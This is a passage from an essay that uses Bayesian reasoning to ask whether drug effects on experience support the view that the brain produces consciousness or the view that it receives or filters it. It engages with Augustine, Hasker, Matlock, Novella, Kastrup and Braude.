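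The example also shows why adding more drugs doesn't help much. If alcohol, LSD, propofol and seven others were separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would favour production by 59,049 to 1. But suppose alcohol alone eliminates the hidden-thought and less-is-more versions. The woman will then expect the next drug to change experience too, whichever of the remaining views is true, so each further drug will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

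Zero is too low for the versions that fail, since their defenders have replies, but raising it makes little difference. If she gives the evidence a probability of 5% on the hidden-thought version and 10% on the less-is-more version, her probability for production is still about 72%.

The way she divided the receiver view matters much more. If she had put its whole 50% on the shaping version, the drug evidence would have left both views at 50%. She could also have divided the production view. Suppose she had given half of its share to a version on which a richer experience needs more brain activity. If Kastrup is right that the scans contradict that version, production would end up at 60% and the shaping version at 40%. There is no correct way to divide either view, so her final figures are only an illustration.

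### What someone would expect without knowing about drugs

A receiver theorist can say that he never believed the two versions that failed. James told his audience from the start that drugs change the quality of our ideas, so he didn't make a false prediction. But he knew about the effects of alcohol before he wrote his lecture, and it's easy to make a theory fit effects you already know about. Production theorists have the same advantage, since Lucretius started from the effects of wine.

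It is fairer to ask what the woman would have expected before she knew about any drugs. If brain activity constitutes experience, a chemical should be able to alter any part of experience, including thought, by altering the right activity. If the brain receives a mind that already exists, it is much less obvious how far the changes should go. In that case, she might well think a drug more likely to affect sight and balance than someone's sense of right and wrong.

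Augustine and the philosopher William Hasker argued about this in the comments on Piccinini's *Dualism and the Afterlife*, a blog post about *The Myth of an Afterlife*. Augustine's example was PCP, a drug related to ketamine. He wrote that PCP compromises people's moral judgement, which shouldn't happen if the mind and brain are separate things, each with its own way of working. Hasker replied that this was only a subjective opinion about how closely two separate things can depend on each other. A mathematician and her computer are separate, but a glitch in the computer can spoil her result.

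Hasker is right that nobody can calculate how probable PCP's effects would be if the independence thesis were true. But his comparison has the same weakness as Descartes's comparison with a craftsman, because PCP affects the tool's user as well as the tool. It still seems more surprising for a drug to impair someone's judgement if that judgement doesn't come from the brain than if it does.

Hasker is also defending a different theory, emergent dualism, on which a soul emerges from the working of the brain and nervous system. In his review of *The Myth of an Afterlife*, he concedes that the evidence from neuroscience is a problem for dualists who follow Descartes, but he thinks it is less of a problem for his own theory. He developed it in the 1970s for reasons other than saving the soul from brain research, and he points out that Karl Popper, who didn't believe in an afterlife, held a similar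 one. Hasker's theory might allow for life after death, with God's help or a replacement brain, but it doesn't support the idea that the brain is a receiver, because if the soul emerges from the brain, the brain produced it.

### A mind that carries on behind the drug

The reincarnation researcher James Matlock defends the hidden-thought version in *Whose Prejudice?*. He grants that "ingested substances" undoubtedly influence conscious awareness, but denies that they must affect the mind as a whole. He thinks most of our personality lies in the subconscious, which can carry on while awareness is impaired, and gives the example of waking after dreamless sleep.

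Augustine calls the idea of a layered mind an extra assumption. Matlock answers that he started with this idea, which he took from the psychical researcher F. W. H. Myers. That's a fair defence against the charge that he made it up to escape an objection, but the idea still needs support. Neuroscientists also believe in unconscious mental processes, which they think happen in the brain. That explains equally well why someone wakes up with her memories and personality intact.

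C. D. Broad objected to the idea that the brain merely expresses a mind, in a 1925 book that Augustine (2022) quotes in *Final Reply*. Broad imagines a cheerful, kind man who becomes gloomy and homicidal after a head injury. If we say that the man is as kind as ever, but that his damaged brain makes him express his kindness by attacking people with carving knives, then Broad says we can't know what anyone is really like. Lifelong philanthropists might be full of malice that some kink in their brains forces them to express by giving money to the poor.

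The objection is just as strong if the man has taken PCP. Matlock could reply that the hidden part of the mind is neither kind nor murderous, and that these traits belong to the part the drug affects. But then it is hard to see what makes the hidden part this man's mind.

### Theories that fit every result

The shaping version survives because its defenders accept that the brain affects experience in every way production theorists think it does. Augustine calls this sort of theory a "dependence-looking independence thesis". He and Fishman compare it to the Omphalos hypothesis. On that hypothesis, God made the world less than ten thousand years ago but made it look much older, so no fossil could count against the hypothesis.

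The same applies to the fairy that Steven Novella imagines living in the wall and making the light when he flips the switch. She always does exactly what the wiring would have done, so the result of each flip has a likelihood ratio of 1, however often he repeats it. Yet in *The Brain Is Not a Receiver*, Novella also claims that we can rule out the receiver view. If that view really is like the fairy, no discovery about the brain could rule it out.

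Novella suggests one way the two views might differ in their predictions. If the brain were a receiver, he argues, neuroscientists should find more and more results they couldn't explain physically, and the brain should look too simple for the mind that goes with it. This is reasonable to expect of a literal receiver, since an engineer who traced every current in a radio would eventually find one in the aerial that nothing in the radio had caused. Novella says neuroscientists have found nothing like this. Hasker replies in his review that they couldn't yet detect a very small influence on the brain, and that nobody knows the minimum brain activity that experience requires.

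Kastrup thinks the filter view leads to a different prediction, that some states of mind won't correspond to any state of the brain. Novella quotes this claim in an earlier post, *What Is Consciousness?* (2012). He objects that mismatches will turn up anyway, because the brain is extremely complicated and our ways of measuring it are crude. This is a good objection to anyone who collects mismatches after the event. Kastrup could answer it by saying beforehand what kind of mismatch he expects, how large it should be, and which drug should cause it.

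*This is your brain on death* compares a man's near-death experience with his later experience on 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic. The researchers suggest that damage to his cortex imitated the effect of a psychedelic. They call this explanation consistent with the transmission theory, but acknowledge that it reduces the need for a source of consciousness outside the physical world. Consistency alone tells us very little, because almost any other explanation based on the brain would have been consistent with the theory too.

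The shaping version can lose support if its defenders make a prediction that could fail. Suppose the woman in the example thinks that, if the shaping version were true, there would be a 20% chance that researchers would by now have confirmed that someone on a psychedelic learned a fact from outside the brain. Researchers have confirmed no such case. That outcome had a probability of 0.8 on the shaping version and about 1 on production, so the odds of shaping to production fall from 1:3 to 0.8:3, and her probability for the shaping version falls from 25% to about 21%. A defender who never expected such a confirmation has no reason to lower his probability, but he also couldn't count a future confirmation as support.

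### Where to start

The woman in the example started with even odds, but many people wouldn't. Suppose a philosopher strongly doubts that neurons could produce experience, and gives production a probability of only 10%. If she divides the receiver view into the same three versions, the drug evidence raises that probability to 25%. A neurologist who starts at 90% ends at about 96%. The likelihood ratio is 3 for both, so both move towards production, but they still disagree about which view is more likely.

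Sudduth, following the statistician Richard Royall, recommends separating the question of how far the present evidence supports a hypothesis from the question of what we should believe. The philosopher and the neurologist can agree on the first and disagree on the second without either making a calculation error.

Augustine and Fishman think the independence thesis should start with a low probability. In a passage Wardell quotes on his blog (2016, *Keith Augustine in "The Myth of an Afterlife"*), they say that scientists generally give a low initial probability to an "extraordinary" hypothesis at odds with what we know about the world. They have in mind a soul that can perceive, think and feel without any biological basis. It's reasonable to take background knowledge into account, but we risk counting the same facts twice. If we start low partly because drugs and injuries affect the mind,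 we can't lower the probability again when we consider the drugs.

Augustine complains that the other side makes the opposite mistake. He says that even the most careful arguments for life after death start with a probability of at least 50%, ignoring the evidence from brain research. If he is right, this omission makes their final figures too high.

In *Not So Fast*, Braude, Barušs and colleagues (2022) accept that the links between mind and brain are evidence, but think that any answer to what they are evidence of depends on assumptions. They give the example of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who removed more and more of the brains of trained rats in the 1920s and found that the rats could still run their maze. Some people concluded that a rat's memories are spread throughout its brain, but Braude and colleagues think the experiments suggest that memories aren't located in the brain at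 all.

The rat experiments alone do not settle whether memories are stored in the brain, but that does not make both answers equally plausible. The rats that finally could not run the maze reportedly could not do anything else either. This fits the idea that memories are spread through the brain, and it is also what we would expect if a rat needs some brain to move. It gives little reason to think that the memories were somewhere else.

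Braude's group also recommends an argument by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. A man shut in a house can see the sky only if the windows are transparent, but it would be rash to conclude that he couldn't see it if he walked outside. According to Secular Frontier, Braude's group takes this to show that the evidence doesn't tie consciousness exclusively to bodily processes. Augustine replies that the comparison only illustrates what McTaggart believed and gives no reason to think it true, just as a bowling ball on a rubber sheet illustrates Einstein's theory of gravity without supporting it. Augustine seems right, because McTaggart has only described a possibility, and how likely we think it is will depend mostly on what we already believed.

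Deviatko argues in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence* that philosophers often demand more evidence for dualism than for physicalism. He thinks this isn't necessarily a mistake, but that it depends on metaphysical assumptions they don't state. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, William Lycan is unusually frank about his own leaning. He is a firm materialist and can't take dualism very seriously, but he says the arguments for materialism fail just as those for dualism do.

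### Does simplicity favour production?

Novella would break the tie between production and the shaping version with Occam's razor, the rule that we shouldn't add unnecessary assumptions. Augustine supports the rule by arguing that a theory with fewer assumptions has fewer ways to be wrong. If a theory needs two independent assumptions and each has a 50% chance of being true, the theory can't be more than 25% likely. Augustine notes that even Braude has written that believers in survival would ordinarily be at a disadvantage because they add to the list of things that exist.

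James replied that neither side can describe its mechanism, but that removes only part of this advantage. Receiver theorists also have to assume a larger consciousness, and nobody has independent evidence that it exists. So the production view still seems somewhat simpler, even if James was right about the mechanisms.

An idealist such as Kastrup would count basic kinds of thing rather than separate assumptions, because he believes in only one kind. But a materialist also believes in only one kind, so their theories are equally simple by this count. Dualism is less simple, whether the dualist thinks the brain produces consciousness or receives it. It's unclear which we should count, and the choice can change which theory looks simpler.

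The hard problem raises the possibility that nothing physical could ever give rise to experience. If so, a physicalist form of production is false, however few assumptions it needs. Novella replies in *What Is Consciousness?* that whether the brain causes consciousness is a separate question from how it does. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone worked out how, because they could observe the relief. In drug trials we can observe the brain changing consciousness, but whether it also produces consciousness is the question in dispute.

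Novella also compares consciousness to life. Biologists once thought that living things must contain a special vital force. As they explained digestion, growth and reproduction, they needed the force to explain less and less, and eventually they dropped the idea. He expects the idea of a consciousness separate from the brain to be dropped in the same way. He is undecided whether solving all the easy problems would leave nothing to explain, or whether some undiscovered brain function is essential to consciousness.

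Novella's comparison of consciousness to digestion may not hold. Digestion is something a body does, so once we know how the body does it, nothing is left to explain. But it seems we could know everything a brain does and still wonder why any of it feels like anything. People who share Novella's view expect this puzzlement to fade as neuroscience improves. It might, but no known drug experiment has made it fade.

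Even if the hard problem is as hard as it looks, it counts against physicalism but not against every form of the production view. Augustine calls many criticisms of reductive physicalism persuasive, but says they don't undermine his claim that minds need brains. A dualist can hold, for instance, that certain brain activity gives rise to experience by a basic law of nature. So someone who gives up physicalism doesn't have to move all of her confidence in it to the receiver view. If the woman in the example took 0.2 away from physicalism before hearing about drugs, and divided it equally between dualist production and the receiver view, her confidence in production as a whole would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4.

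The hard problem is also the main difference between the receiver and the fairy in the wall. If neuroscientists could explain why brain activity gives rise to experience as fully as physicists can explain a light bulb, the shaping version would still fit every drug trial, but we would have no more reason to believe it than to believe in the fairy.
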